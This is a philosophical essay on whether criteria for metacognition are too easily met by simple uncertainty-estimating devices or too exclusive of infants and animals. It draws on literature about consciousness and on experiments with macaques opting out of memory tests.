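# The dilemma facing restricted criteria for metacognition: too easily met or too exclusive

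## Uncertainty estimation, metacognition and the triviality objection

Metacognition is cognition about one's own cognition. A student exercises it when she judges that she has not yet learned a chapter and goes back to it, as does a witness who reports that he is only fairly sure he recognises a face. Psychologists began measuring such judgements in the 1960s, in studies of human memory, and have since looked for them in perception and reasoning, in young children and in other animals. Philosophers are interested in metacognition because it seems to be a modest form of self-awareness that a creature could have without language or any idea of itself as a person with a past and a future. If an animal can tell that it does not know something, it is apparently aware of at least one fact about its own mind.

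However, many simple devices also compute how likely they are to be wrong and act on the result. If that is enough for metacognition, and metacognition is enough for self-awareness, then these devices are self-aware. Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion. The usual response is to require something more than an estimate of uncertainty, but there is no agreement on what that should be.

### Two ideas of metacognition

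In 1965, before the term "metacognition" existed, the psychologist Josef Hart showed that people can reliably judge, from a "feeling of knowing", whether they will remember a name they can't currently recall. The entry on metacognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts that the developmental psychologist John Flavell coined the term in the following decade, by analogy with "metalanguage", to mean "knowledge and cognition of cognitive phenomena". Flavell thought of metacognition as a kind of social cognition. On his view, a child has to be able to attribute mental states to people, including herself, before she can think about her own memory, and that ability, which psychologists call mindreading, emerges at around the age of five.

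Other psychologists came to metacognition from the control of behaviour. George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram had argued in 1960 that the mind controls its activity through feedback loops, which repeatedly compare the current state with the desired one and act to close the gap. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, developed a similar scheme that most researchers in the field adopted. It splits cognitive processes into two levels. The object-level does the ordinary work, such as storing or retrieving a word, and the meta-level contains a model of the object-level. In monitoring, the meta-level updates its model using information from the object-level. In control, the meta-level changes what the object-level is doing by starting, continuing or stopping a process. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

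The meta-level has a model of the object-level, but the object-level has no model of the meta-level. So two department heads who tell each other about their departments do not form a meta-level and an object-level. A spy who learns all about a system but cannot affect it has monitoring without control. A student preparing for an exam has both. She decides how well she needs to know each item, studies it, judges how well she knows it now, and stops when the judgement reaches the target. The judgement can be badly wrong and still guide her studying. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens mention, students who were told to study each item until they were sure of perfect recall later recalled 49 per cent.

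Flavell defines metacognition by what the thinking is about. Nelson and Narens define it by how information moves between the parts of a system, and their diagram does not require the system to have a concept of memory or belief. Nagel (2014), in *The Meanings of Metacognition*, traces the disagreement to the prefix "meta", which can suggest either "about" or "above". One process can sit above another, monitoring and adjusting it, and it may still be unclear whether the first is about the second in the way a thought is about something.

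### From uncertainty to self-awareness

Most experimental work concerns one kind of metacognitive judgement, confidence. According to Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, neuroscientists have concentrated on confidence, or its complement, uncertainty, because it suits computational modelling and neural measurement. Estimating uncertainty here means computing how likely one's own estimate or answer is to be wrong.

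Another advantage of uncertainty is that experimenters can look for it in subjects that cannot talk. The standard method is the opt-out task, in which the subject may decline a hard trial for a small sure reward or to avoid a penalty. Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* describes an early version, in which the psychologist David Smith trained a dolphin named Natua to choose one lever for a low sound and another for a high one. Smith then added a third lever, which brought on an easier trial, and Natua learned to press it only when the sounds were hard to tell apart. Smith concluded that the dolphin must recognise when he does not know something, and so must be reflecting on how much he knows.

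Some sources link metacognition to self-awareness more cautiously than others. Smith, Shields and Washburn (2004), in *The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition*, suggest that work on animals' uncertainty monitoring could extend the study of animal self-awareness. The introduction to *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task* says that the metacognition of adult humans "may be intimately connected" to self-awareness and consciousness. Scientific American's *Dicey Proposition*, a podcast script about monkeys that bet on their own answers, ran under the unqualified claim "Animals Are Self-Aware".

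The step from metacognition to self-awareness has some plausibility. If metacognition is cognition about one's own cognition, it is about a part of oneself, and awareness of a part of oneself sounds like a thin sort of self-awareness. The step also promises a test for self-awareness that does not depend on speech. The difficulty is that things that do not seem self-aware would also pass the test.

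### A thermometer that declines to answer

Suppose a box contains two thermometers and is built to determine whether the room is warmer than 20 degrees. Thermometer A reads 20 with an error variance of 1. (Variance is the average squared error, so A is typically off by about one degree.) Thermometer B reads 23 with an error variance of 4, so it is typically off by about two degrees. Neither reads systematically high or low, and their errors are independent.

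The box averages the two readings and gives each a weight in proportion to the inverse of its variance, which is the weighting that yields the most precise average. The inverses are 1 and 0.25, and they sum to 1.25. So A gets a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and B a weight of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and the results are:

- estimate: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 23 = 20.6
- variance of the estimate: 1/1.25 = 0.8

The variance of 0.8 is smaller than that of either thermometer alone, which is the point of combining them.

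The box then calculates how likely its answer is to be correct. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the box has no other information about the room, the probabilities for the true temperature form a bell curve centred on 20.6, with a standard deviation of √0.8, or about 0.89. Twenty degrees is 0.6/0.89, or about 0.67, standard deviations below the centre, so roughly 75 per cent of the area under the curve lies above it. The best answer is therefore "yes, warmer", with about one chance in four of being wrong.

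Finally, the box has a rule to answer only if the probability of being right is above 0.8. Because the probability is 0.75, it gives no answer and lights a lamp marked "pass".

The 0.8 threshold need not be arbitrary. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and a pass earns 0.2. At a 0.75 probability of being right, the expected score from answering is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so passing is better. Answering is better exactly when the probability is above 0.8. These scores have the structure of the opt-out task that Langland-Hassan describes in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, where opting out earns less than a correct response but is preferable to the penalty for an error, typically a time delay.

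If the variances are fixed, the lamp merely marks a band of temperatures close to 20, because the box passes whenever its estimate falls within about 0.75 degrees of 20. The lamp then has more to do with the room than with the box. If the variances can change, whether the box passes also depends on the reliability of its own thermometers. An estimate of 20.8 with a variance of 0.8 gives a probability of about 0.81, and the box answers. If the error variance of both thermometers doubles, the same estimate gives a probability of about 0.74, and the box passes. The box can measure this reliability for itself, for example by taking a run of readings while the room is steady and computing their scatter.

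The box fits Nelson and Narens's scheme fairly well. The thermometers and the averaging are the object level, and the part that holds the variances and applies the rule is the meta-level. Information about reliability passes up, a decision to withhold the answer passes down, and the thermometers have no model of the meta-level. The fit is weakest for the meta-level's own model. Nelson and Narens require a dynamic model and give a mental simulation as their example, whereas the box has two numbers that it updates from time to time. It is debatable whether that counts, though it would be odd if the size of the model were the whole difference between a thermometer and a self-aware creature.

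The box also does roughly what Natua did, answering the easy trials and taking the safe option on the hard ones. Much more elaborate machines do the same. Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, produced a confidence rating with each answer and used it to decide whether to buzz. Human confidence follows such estimates too. *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* describes models that estimate both the location or pitch of a sound and the uncertainty of that estimate. People's bets on individual trials closely tracked the models' uncertainty. This match does not prove that people arrive at their bets the way the models do, but it makes it hard to identify anything in the betting that a computed uncertainty does not account for.

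### The triviality objection

Put as an argument, the objection is short:

1. A system that estimates its own uncertainty and acts on the estimate is metacognitive.
2. A metacognitive system is, at least minimally, self-aware.
3. The thermometer device estimates its own uncertainty and acts on the estimate.
4. So the thermometer device is, at least minimally, self-aware.

The conclusion is absurd, and the claim about the device follows from arithmetic. So either estimating uncertainty does not suffice for metacognition, or metacognition does not suffice for self-awareness.

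The closest published argument to this is in Langland-Hassan's commentary on a book by the philosopher Joëlle Proust. He considers the idea that a system is metacognitive if it represents the content of its own mental states, even if it has no concept of a mental state. He argues that, on this idea, metacognition occurs wherever one cognitive process has the function of monitoring, controlling or calibrating another, which happens all the time in the basic processes behind perception and movement: "Suddenly fly-swatting and jump-roping become metacognitive events." He thinks we would then seem to have lost sight of the original aim of understanding an organism's awareness of its own mind, though he adds in a footnote that the question is more delicate than he can address there. The encyclopedia entry reports a similar complaint about keeping one's balance.

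The box may well have no cognition, and therefore no cognition about cognition. But the problem remains, because the human nervous system carries out the same calculation. Nagel notes that when people combine sight and touch, the weight each sense receives matches its current precision almost perfectly, and it shifts towards touch and hearing as darkness falls. These processes belong to a perceiver with a mind, yet nobody wants to say that feeling for a light switch in the dark involves self-awareness. The thermometer device is useful because it isolates the calculation from everything else in the human case.

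People often conflate three claims about such a device: that it estimates its uncertainty, that it is metacognitive, and that it is self-aware. The first is true by construction. The second depends on the definition of metacognition, and specialists disagree even about the human version. Nagel says that combining the senses does not count as metacognitive "in anyone's books", since no separate function evaluates the senses; the weighting results from the way neurons encode probabilities. But Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, published the same year, do count it. They reject the loose definition on which every form of cognitive control is metacognition, and require the control process to use a representation of some property of a cognitive process. On their view, the brain meets this requirement if it uses the variance in a population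 of neurons to determine how much influence a percept should have.

The lamp is a harder case than the weighting. Nagel holds that in genuine metacognition information about one subsystem serves as input to another, and the box does feed its variance into a separate rule about whether to answer. But there are still deflationary readings. Langland-Hassan reports the psychologist Josef Perner's point that a subject may opt out because it judges the trial to be difficult. "This room is hot" depends on the speaker's state but is about the room, and the lamp might likewise mean "hard case" rather than "I am unsure". Fleming and colleagues class opting out, taken alone, as first-order behaviour because it is not a decision about another decision. They also warn that judging one's own previous answer need not involve representing the act of answering, since the judgement could rest on information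 about the stimulus.

Nobody believes the claim that the device is self-aware, and it would not follow even if the device were metacognitive. Fleming and colleagues describe a distinction, due to the psychologist Janet Metcalfe and her co-workers, between judgements about objects in the world, judgements about mental representations, and judgements whose referent includes the self. Metcalfe's group treated judgements of one's own performance as about representations, and judgements of agency, of whether one is causing what happens, as about the self. In a movement task, patients with schizophrenia judged their performance normally but their agency abnormally. So people can still evaluate how well they are doing when something more like awareness of themselves as the doer is disturbed. This evidence comes from one task and one clinical group, but it is a reason not to infer self-awareness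 directly from a confidence judgement.

The objection is to the inference from uncertainty estimation through metacognition to self-awareness. It leaves intact the claim that the device estimates its uncertainty, and because it depends entirely on how incredible it is to call the device self-aware, it does not show that the device lacks metacognition. A researcher who uses "metacognition" as a technical term for a kind of monitoring and control can consistently apply it to very simple systems, and Nagel concedes that the breadth of the term is to some extent arbitrary. Shea and colleagues describe the form of metacognition they find in many animals as undemanding, something that simple reinforcement learning could produce. But a researcher who uses the term this way has to give up the idea that metacognition by itself is evidence of self-awareness, which was much of what made Natua's third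 lever exciting.

Most writers prefer to tighten the definition of metacognition and keep its link to self-awareness. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a December 2024 review, finds a consensus that at least some species have mechanisms for monitoring and controlling their own cognitive processes, but no agreement on whether those mechanisms count as metacognition. The preference for a tighter definition explains this disagreement, because researchers accept the same data but differ over which condition, or restricted criterion, a system must meet beyond estimating its uncertainty.

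The criterion for metacognition could be restricted in several ways. Perner and the philosopher Peter Carruthers require thoughts about one's own mind that use concepts of mental states. Some of those who answer the complaint about balance require a conscious feeling. A more computational criterion might draw on *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017), which contrasts simpler models of confidence with a "second-order" model, in which one part of a system infers how well a distinct part has performed, much as it might infer someone else's performance. The dilemma is that a criterion has to exclude the thermometer device and still include the one-year-olds, the monkeys and the adults who correct their errors without noticing them, and none seems able to do both.

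## The dilemma, premise by premise

The argument has three premises, and two of them lay down what a good criterion has to do:

1. A good restricted criterion excludes simple devices, such as the thermometer device.
2. A good restricted criterion includes infants, animals and implicit self-monitoring, which is the adjustment human adults make to their own errors or uncertainty without awareness or report of them.
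3. Every restricted criterion on offer either includes simple devices or leaves out infants, animals or implicit self-monitoring.
4. So no restricted criterion on offer is good.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks they have a good criterion must reject one of them.

To illustrate premise 3, suppose a metacognitive system must learn from its own mistakes. An engineer can meet this condition by giving the box a counter for its wrong answers and making it raise its threshold as the count goes up. Suppose instead that the system must think of its uncertainty as a state of mind, using a concept such as belief. The box fails, but on Flavell's view so does every child under about five. Some criteria are both too easily met and too exclusive. If metacognition required the ability to state that one is unsure, a box with a printer would pass and a one-year-old would not.

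A longer list in premise 2 makes premise 3 easier to defend. A criterion that has to include infants, animals and implicit self-monitoring fails if it leaves out any one of them. But a longer list also makes premise 2 harder to defend, since someone might think that monkeys have a good claim to metacognition and that the unnoticed correction of a typing slip has none.

The list also mixes creatures with processes. An adult who corrects a slip without noticing it has plenty of other thoughts about her own mind, so any plausible criterion for metacognitive creatures will include her. But a criterion for metacognitive processes might exclude the correction. So the dilemma must be about criteria for processes, which the same person can meet on one occasion and fail on another.

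### From a survey to a general argument

Premise 3 covers only the criteria that people have proposed so far, so the only way to defend it is to go through them. If someone comes up with a new criterion that excludes the box and includes everything on the list, the argument is no longer interesting. A more ambitious version would be that no functional criterion could do both. A functional criterion is a condition on what a system's states do (what causes them, what they cause and how they interact), whatever the system is made of. If this version were sound, no new proposal could defeat it, but it needs a reason that covers criteria nobody has thought of yet.

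In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block argues against functionalism, the theory that a mental state such as pain is whatever state has the right causes and effects. He calls a theory liberal if it ascribes minds to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies minds to things that have them. He argues that a functionalist theory drawn from common-sense psychology is liberal because it would ascribe a mind to a robot controlled by a crowd of little men in its head, each carrying out one of a set of instructions that reproduces a person's behaviour. A theory tied to the detailed findings of human psychology can exclude that robot, but it would also exclude Martians who enjoy our films and read our philosophy journals but whose minds work differently underneath. The charge of chauvinism was awkward because functionalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, had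 a reputation for being less chauvinist than the view that each type of mental state is a type of brain state.

Block then looks for a way of describing a mind's inputs and outputs that avoids both faults. He first reports that every proposal he has seen or thought of has one or the other. For example, a theory that defines outputs as movements of arms and legs denies minds to intelligent snakes. If the theory instead labels them only "output 1" and "output 2", it attributes a mind to the economy of Bolivia, provided that a rich enough eccentric manipulates it into the right pattern.

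Block then gives a reason to expect trouble with any physical description. A badly burned person might communicate by producing brain waves in Morse code, and her brain would then be part of her output device. Functionalists already hold that no single physical description fits the brain states of all possible minds. By the same reasoning, none fits all their outputs. Block doesn't think this argument is conclusive, but he thinks it shifts the burden of proof, so that those who believe in a suitable description have to sketch one.

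Block's reason doesn't carry over to metacognition, because it concerns physical descriptions, and the criteria for metacognition are already abstract. A general argument about metacognition would have to prove that a simple device could meet one long condition combining every functional property that the cases in premise 2 share. Any functional criterion that includes all of these cases is itself one of the shared properties, so a simple device that met the long condition would meet every such criterion, and the argument would succeed. If no simple device could meet the long condition, then that condition is a functional criterion that includes the cases and excludes simple devices, and the argument fails.

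The argument then depends on how much the cases share, and they share a great deal if we count properties of the whole creature. Infants, monkeys and human adults all learn, pursue goals, and fit what they find out into what they already know. No thermometer device does all of this, and a machine that did would not be simple. A defender of the general argument could reply that most of these properties have nothing to do with metacognition, so a criterion built from them would separate the creatures from the device without explaining the difference.

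That is a fair reply, but it adds the premise that only properties of the monitoring process itself are relevant. The general argument is probably unsound without this premise but looks promising with it, since an unnoticed correction may involve little more than comparing an outcome with a prediction, which a box can do. The premise isn't obviously true, though. A monitoring process might count as metacognition partly because of the larger system that uses its results.

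### Whether being easy to build is a defect

A cheap pocket calculator can add. The objection that it only shuffles symbols that its users read as numbers applies equally to an expensive calculator. So even if a capacity is easy to build, that does not show that a cheap device lacks it. How easy a capacity is to build depends partly on engineers' skill, so it changes as they improve.

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) also use the calculator in an argument about consciousness. In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, they point out that a basic calculator beats most people at finding the square root of 2, presumably without being conscious. They accept that the calculator computes, but argue that adding cognition to a network doesn't guarantee adding consciousness. They also deny that size makes the difference, since a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours,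 is not obviously a better candidate for consciousness than a chain of three.

So premise 1 can't rest on the box being cheap or small. It has to rest on the box not being self-aware, and there are two ways to support that. One is to judge the case directly: look at the box, understand how it works, and conclude that there's no self-awareness in it. The other is to appeal to a general claim that self-awareness is rare or demanding. (Only "demanding" matters here. Vision takes a lot of machinery and is very common.)

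The triviality objection needs only the direct judgement that the device isn't self-aware, which hardly anyone disputes for the thermometer device. The dilemma relies more heavily on such judgements, because each new criterion brings a new device to judge. The box with an error counter is followed by a box with a model of its own averaging unit, then by one whose model includes a symbol for the box as a whole. With each addition, the judgement becomes less secure. At some point, a person who still wants to reject the device has to say that self-awareness takes more than this, which the defender of the criterion denies. So the dilemma does need the claim that self-awareness is demanding, at least for the more elaborate criteria.

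The philosopher Henry Shevlin's undated draft *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument* applies the same kind of reasoning to consciousness. If a theory makes some mechanism sufficient for consciousness, and someone could build or design a simple system that has the mechanism but isn't conscious, then the theory is false. This argument attacks theories for including too much but, unlike the dilemma, doesn't ask whether a stricter theory would include too little. Shevlin presents it as a conditional challenge because he doesn't show in detail that every theory has a simple realisation. He bases the judgement that the simple system isn't conscious on strong criteria he says we already have for ascribing consciousness, such as some degree of general intelligence, which simple robots don't meet. Those criteria are a version of the claim that consciousness is demanding.

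A theorist can accept the odd result. According to integrated information theory, a system's consciousness depends on how its parts interact and is measured by a quantity called phi. Shevlin recounts that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a large arrangement of simple logic gates with an arbitrarily high phi, and that Giulio Tononi, who developed the theory, accepted that such a system would be conscious. Shevlin thinks this is a problem because consciousness is a "thick concept", one that carries a value judgement as well as a description. People who learn that something is conscious tend to grant it some moral status. By contrast, many would be willing to say that a simple robot has attention, learning or memory.

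If "minimally self-aware" means only that a system keeps track of some of its own states, then minimal self-awareness is like memory, and a simple device can have it without any problem. If it means that someone is aware of being unsure, then it is like consciousness, and it is embarrassing to count the box as having it. The word "minimal" makes it easy to shift between these meanings, so a researcher can use the first to defend the box and the second to explain why a dolphin's third lever matters.

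Premise 1 also creates a problem for anyone who wants to keep premise 2. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, reports a common argument against insect consciousness: insects do many impressive things, but we could design a robot that does them too, and we wouldn't think the robot conscious. If this were a good argument, it would apply to far more than insects. An engineer could presumably build a machine that matches a monkey's performance on every opt-out task so far. If that were enough to show that the monkey has no metacognition, premise 1 would exclude one of the cases that premise 2 requires a criterion to include.

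Premise 1 is easier to defend as a claim about evidence. If the box meets a criterion, then meeting it isn't enough to show that a monkey has something the box lacks. This is true whether or not anyone can prove that the box isn't self-aware. The monkey may well have further properties that make its performance significant, but then the criterion should include those properties.

### Why leaving out infants and animals would count against a criterion

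The experiments on infants and animals don't on their own show that their subjects have metacognition, so they can't by themselves refute a criterion that excludes those subjects. Whether Natua exercised metacognition when he pressed the third lever depends on what metacognition requires, which is what a criterion is supposed to specify. Someone who thinks that metacognition requires concepts of mental states can accept every observation of Natua's behavior and still deny that it involved metacognition, so citing the experiments against her assumes that her criterion is wrong.

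Birch finds a similar circularity in research on consciousness. According to global workspace theory, a mental representation becomes conscious when a mechanism in the brain broadcasts it to many other systems, such as those for planning, reasoning and speech. The evidence for the theory comes from human adults who can report their experiences. To apply the theory to an animal, we have to know how many of the receiving systems consciousness can do without. To find this out, we would need to know which animals and which people with brain damage are conscious, which is what the theory was meant to establish.

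Block encounters the problem when he considers a "universal psychology" that would cover all creatures with minds. He says that if we use another theory of mind to decide which creatures those are, we might as well accept that theory instead. But he also describes a way to avoid the problem. Sciences such as genetics and linguistics began with a rough, intuitive idea of their subject matter and looked for laws that held for most of it. Researchers could likewise treat infants and monkeys as provisional examples of metacognition and look for a criterion that fits most of the examples and explains what they have in common.

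This avoids the circle but weakens premise 2, because provisional examples can be revised. If a criterion explained a great deal about confidence, learning and error but left out one-year-olds, it might be reasonable to drop them from the examples. So a criterion that excludes some of the examples isn't automatically bad.

On this approach, experiments can still help to establish whether monkeys meet a criterion once someone has stated it. They might also show that monkeys and human adults rely on the same mechanism when they decline a hard trial. That would be a reason to classify the two together without presupposing any particular criterion. But if adults also have thoughts about their minds that monkeys lack, a critic could still say that the shared mechanism isn't what makes the adult's case metacognition.

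A better reason to count exclusion as a problem is that philosophers wanted the notion of metacognition to capture a form of self-awareness that creatures without language could have. A criterion that requires the abilities of a speaking five-year-old would defeat that purpose. This reason doesn't beg the question about Natua, because it doesn't depend on what he can do.

However, it has force only for people who share that purpose. Flavell made metacognition depend on mindreading, so for him a one-year-old's lack of metacognition would be a finding about development. Carruthers similarly accepts that his criterion excludes many creatures. Premise 2 doesn't show that either is mistaken, because they want to use the word "metacognition" for a different purpose.

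The purpose also doesn't fully support premise 2. It requires a criterion to leave room for creatures without language, but it doesn't guarantee that dolphins or one-year-olds will meet it. If a criterion doesn't mention language and dolphins turn out to fail it, that would be disappointing, but it wouldn't make the criterion defective. So "too exclusive" can mean that a criterion rules out infants and animals from the start, or merely that they happen not to meet it, and only the first is clearly a fault.

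Implicit self-monitoring is the most awkward case on the list. The person isn't aware of it, so it's strange to insist that a criterion for self-awareness should include it. It makes more sense as an example of metacognition, since the brain detects an error in its own performance and adjusts to it. But the box is absurd mainly as an example of self-awareness.

The demand to exclude simple devices is strongest for a criterion of self-awareness, and the demand to include implicit self-monitoring is strongest for a criterion of metacognition. A theorist who separates the two notions therefore escapes the dilemma. One who doesn't could drop the demand to include implicit self-monitoring, but would still have to find a criterion that excludes the box and fits infants and animals.

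### Similar arguments about consciousness

Herzog and colleagues' small network argument is the argument most similar to the triviality objection. For each of several models of consciousness, they describe a tiny network that has that model's key feature. Two neurons connected to each other form a recurrent system, in which signals travel back as well as forward. Three interconnected neurons can fire in synchrony. A thermostat is a closed loop of perception and action, and they model it with two neurons, one for the sensor and one for the switch. Nine neurons in three groups satisfy even a complexity measure that is higher for tightly linked clusters with many internal states.

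The usual response is to add an ingredient, and they reply that this is easy to do too. Attention, for instance, takes one extra input from a second group of neurons, which may be very small. They suggest that similar considerations apply to theories that appeal to metarepresentation, the representation of a representation, but they don't construct a network for them. They regard most of these features as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and offer the argument as a benchmark for future models.

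The 2007 argument objected only that theories include too much. *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) also requires a theory to determine which systems other than awake humans are conscious. The paper calls the difficulty of doing this the "other systems argument". Higher-order thought theory, on which a state is conscious when the subject has a thought about it, faces one problem or the other depending on what counts as a thought. If any second stage of computation counts, a small network can have a thought. If a thought is a complex process found only in human brains, the theory doesn't determine whether other systems are conscious. Doerig and colleagues propose that theories with such loosely defined mechanisms may be unable to avoid both problems at once.

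This comes very close to the dilemma about metacognition, and it even concerns a theory on which the mind represents its own states. But Doerig and colleagues blame vagueness, so a theory could in principle escape by becoming more precise. According to the dilemma, the criteria fail even when stated precisely. The other systems argument also doesn't depend on a list of creatures that a theory must include. A theory could answer it with a strong argument that only humans are conscious, whereas a criterion for metacognition that only adult humans could meet would violate premise 2.

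Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, reply on behalf of perceptual reality monitoring, the theory that consciousness depends on a mechanism that judges whether activity in the senses reflects the world. The mechanism has to distinguish activity that the brain generates itself from activity that comes from outside, and meaningful signals from noise. Most importantly, in their view, it must send its output to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. A network of a few neurons does none of this. Michel and Lau say that a machine with the right mechanism could be conscious in principle, though they suspect that it might have to be so similar to a brain that it would essentially be biological.

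The reply shows how a criterion can exclude simple devices without being vague. On this view, the thermometer device does assess the noise in its sensors, but that is not enough, because the assessment goes to a threshold and a lamp, and the device has no beliefs for it to inform. The exclusion therefore depends partly on the surrounding system. Doerig and colleagues warn that an ingredient added to rescue a theory may turn out to explain more than the original mechanism does. If general reasoning separates the monkey from the device, it is unclear how much monitoring contributes.

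It also matters how general the reasoning must be. Requiring a system to reason as adult humans do excludes infants and monkeys, but if a few kinds of learned choice are enough, an engineer can build them into a simple device. There may be a standard between the two that monkeys meet and simple devices don't, and the small network argument doesn't rule it out. But that standard would exclude implicit self-monitoring whenever its results don't reach the person's beliefs. So Michel and Lau's approach offers a way out of the dilemma mainly to those who already don't count implicit self-monitoring as metacognition.

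Shevlin (2021), in *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem*, raises a different difficulty. Animals and machines are unlikely to share the exact human architecture, so a theory based on humans has to describe its mechanism more abstractly to apply to them, and it's unclear how abstractly. de Weerd (2024), in *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness*, illustrates this with two statements by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of global workspace theory. In one, consciousness is just the sharing of information across the brain. In the other, the capacity to report is a key feature of a conscious state. The human evidence fits both, because human brains share information widely and humans can report.

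Shevlin objects that the most detailed description and the most abstract one both have counterintuitive results, much like the two failures in the dilemma. But the specificity problem is that some intermediate description is correct and we can't yet tell which. According to the dilemma, no criterion on offer, however abstract, draws the line in the right place. If several criteria all included the monkeys and excluded the box, the dilemma would be solved, but we could still face the specificity problem.

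Birch's "dilemma of demandingness" concerns the evidence for sufficient conditions for consciousness. A healthy human brain with its full broadcasting network is very plausibly sufficient, but no other animal has that network. Weaker conditions apply to more animals but have less evidence behind them. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, for example, holds that midbrain mechanisms suffice without any cortex. To support this, he must rely on subjects who can't report their experiences, such as children born with severe damage to the cortex. Critics reply that these children usually have some cortex left. They also cite blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of the visual field, even though the midbrain is intact.

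The strict condition in Birch's dilemma is only a sufficient condition for consciousness, so an animal that fails it may still be conscious. A restricted criterion for metacognition is also a necessary condition, so whatever fails it is not metacognitive. Such a criterion can therefore be too exclusive, by wrongly ruling out animals that are metacognitive, while Birch's strict condition only leaves the question open for animals that fail it. Birch responds to his dilemma by giving up the search for sufficient conditions and looking for a cluster of abilities linked to consciousness.

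De Weerd argues that Birch and Shevlin both ask too much of theories by assuming that a theory must specify one sufficient condition, or one level of detail, and then give a yes or no for each animal. De Weerd instead proposes that theorists keep several versions of a theory, from the most detailed to the most abstract, and attach a probability to each. If global workspace theory is true, for example, a system with something very close to the full human network might have a 0.9 chance of being conscious, and one that merely transmits and shares information a 0.2 chance. On this approach, theorists don't need to find the right level of detail first, and an animal that lacks some human feature may still get a substantial probability.

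This seems a good answer to Birch and Shevlin, whose problems concern how to extend a theory to creatures we're unsure about, but it does less to resolve the dilemma. The designer of the thermometer device knows how every part of it works. If she gives it a 0.2 chance of being metacognitive, the number reflects her uncertainty about what metacognition is, which a criterion was supposed to reduce. De Weerd's probabilities also presuppose that the theory is true, and de Weerd allows that a bad clash with intuition may count against the theory. The dilemma gives a reason to doubt each criterion before anyone uses it to assign probabilities to monkeys.

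## Animals, infants and unconscious self-monitoring: what the experiments show

Premise 2 groups infants, animals and implicit self-monitoring together, but the evidence for them is uneven. It is strongest for rhesus macaques, which decline memory tests they would probably fail, even when they have to decide before seeing the test. The evidence for human infants is good but more limited. There are few observations of adults adjusting to errors they haven't noticed, and it is unclear what drives the adjustment. Capuchin monkeys are a doubtful case, and pigeons have not reliably opted out of hard trials.

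Researchers mostly agree about how the macaques and infants behaved, but disagree about whether the behaviour depended on something inside the subject and, if so, whether the subject was judging its own mind or only the task.

### Macaques that turn down memory tests

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in Robert Hampton's *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001). Hampton showed macaques a picture on a touchscreen, made them wait, and then had them pick it out from a set of four. He lengthened the wait until they got some trials right and others wrong. On two-thirds of trials, two icons appeared after the wait, before the four pictures. Touching one icon started the test, which brought a favourite food for a right answer. Touching the other skipped the test and guaranteed a less attractive food. On the remaining third of trials, the monkey had to take the test.

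The forced trials provide a baseline for judging whether the monkeys skipped tests at random. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60 per cent of trials and guesses among the four on the rest. If it takes every test, it will be right 70 per cent of the time, 60 points from memory and 10 from luck. If it skips tests at random, its accuracy on the tests it takes will still be 70 per cent. If it skips exactly the trials on which it has forgotten, it will be right every time. Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on the tests they had to take, so they were not skipping at random.

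Hampton's monkeys might still have been responding to something other than their memory. A noise or a bout of grooming during the wait could make a monkey forget the picture, and the monkey could learn that rewards are rare after such interruptions. To check this, Hampton occasionally left out the picture at the start of a trial and kept everything else the same. The monkeys turned down the great majority of these tests. They also turned down more tests after long waits than after short ones. Because the pictures changed every day, the monkeys could not learn which ones were hard to remember.

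Templer (2009), in *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, a thesis that Hampton supervised, extended the result using hidden food instead of pictures. Six macaques had to remember which of four places held the food. They did better when they could decline the test for a less preferred reward than when they had to take it. They also declined appropriately in three altered versions of the task, two that weakened their memory and one that improved it. Templer and Hampton (2011) published this work in a journal as *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*. One weakness is that the monkeys had the option to decline at the same time as the test, which Hampton's original design had avoided.

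In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018) used a harder memory task. Monkeys saw five images in a row and then had to pick which of two of them had come first. When the two had appeared close together, the monkeys made more mistakes and were more likely to avoid the test. Nothing in the two images shows how close together they appeared, so the monkeys could not simply have been avoiding images that looked difficult.

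Other experimenters ask for the judgement after the answer. Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, first trained macaques to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks and then gave them a memory task. As *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes the procedure, a monkey saw six pictures and then nine, only one of which had been among the six. It touched the picture it recognised and then chose an icon for high or low confidence. The high-confidence icon brought a large reward after a correct answer and nothing after an error, while the low-confidence icon brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after correct answers than after errors, before they had any feedback.

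Ferrigno et al. (2019) describe a version with tokens, in which a large bet wins three tokens if the monkey is right and loses three if it is wrong, while a small bet always gains one. If the monkey is right with probability p, a large bet earns 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3 tokens on average, which is more than one when p is above two-thirds. So to win as many tokens as possible, a monkey needs something that varies with its chance of being right, as the thermometer device does to select when to answer.

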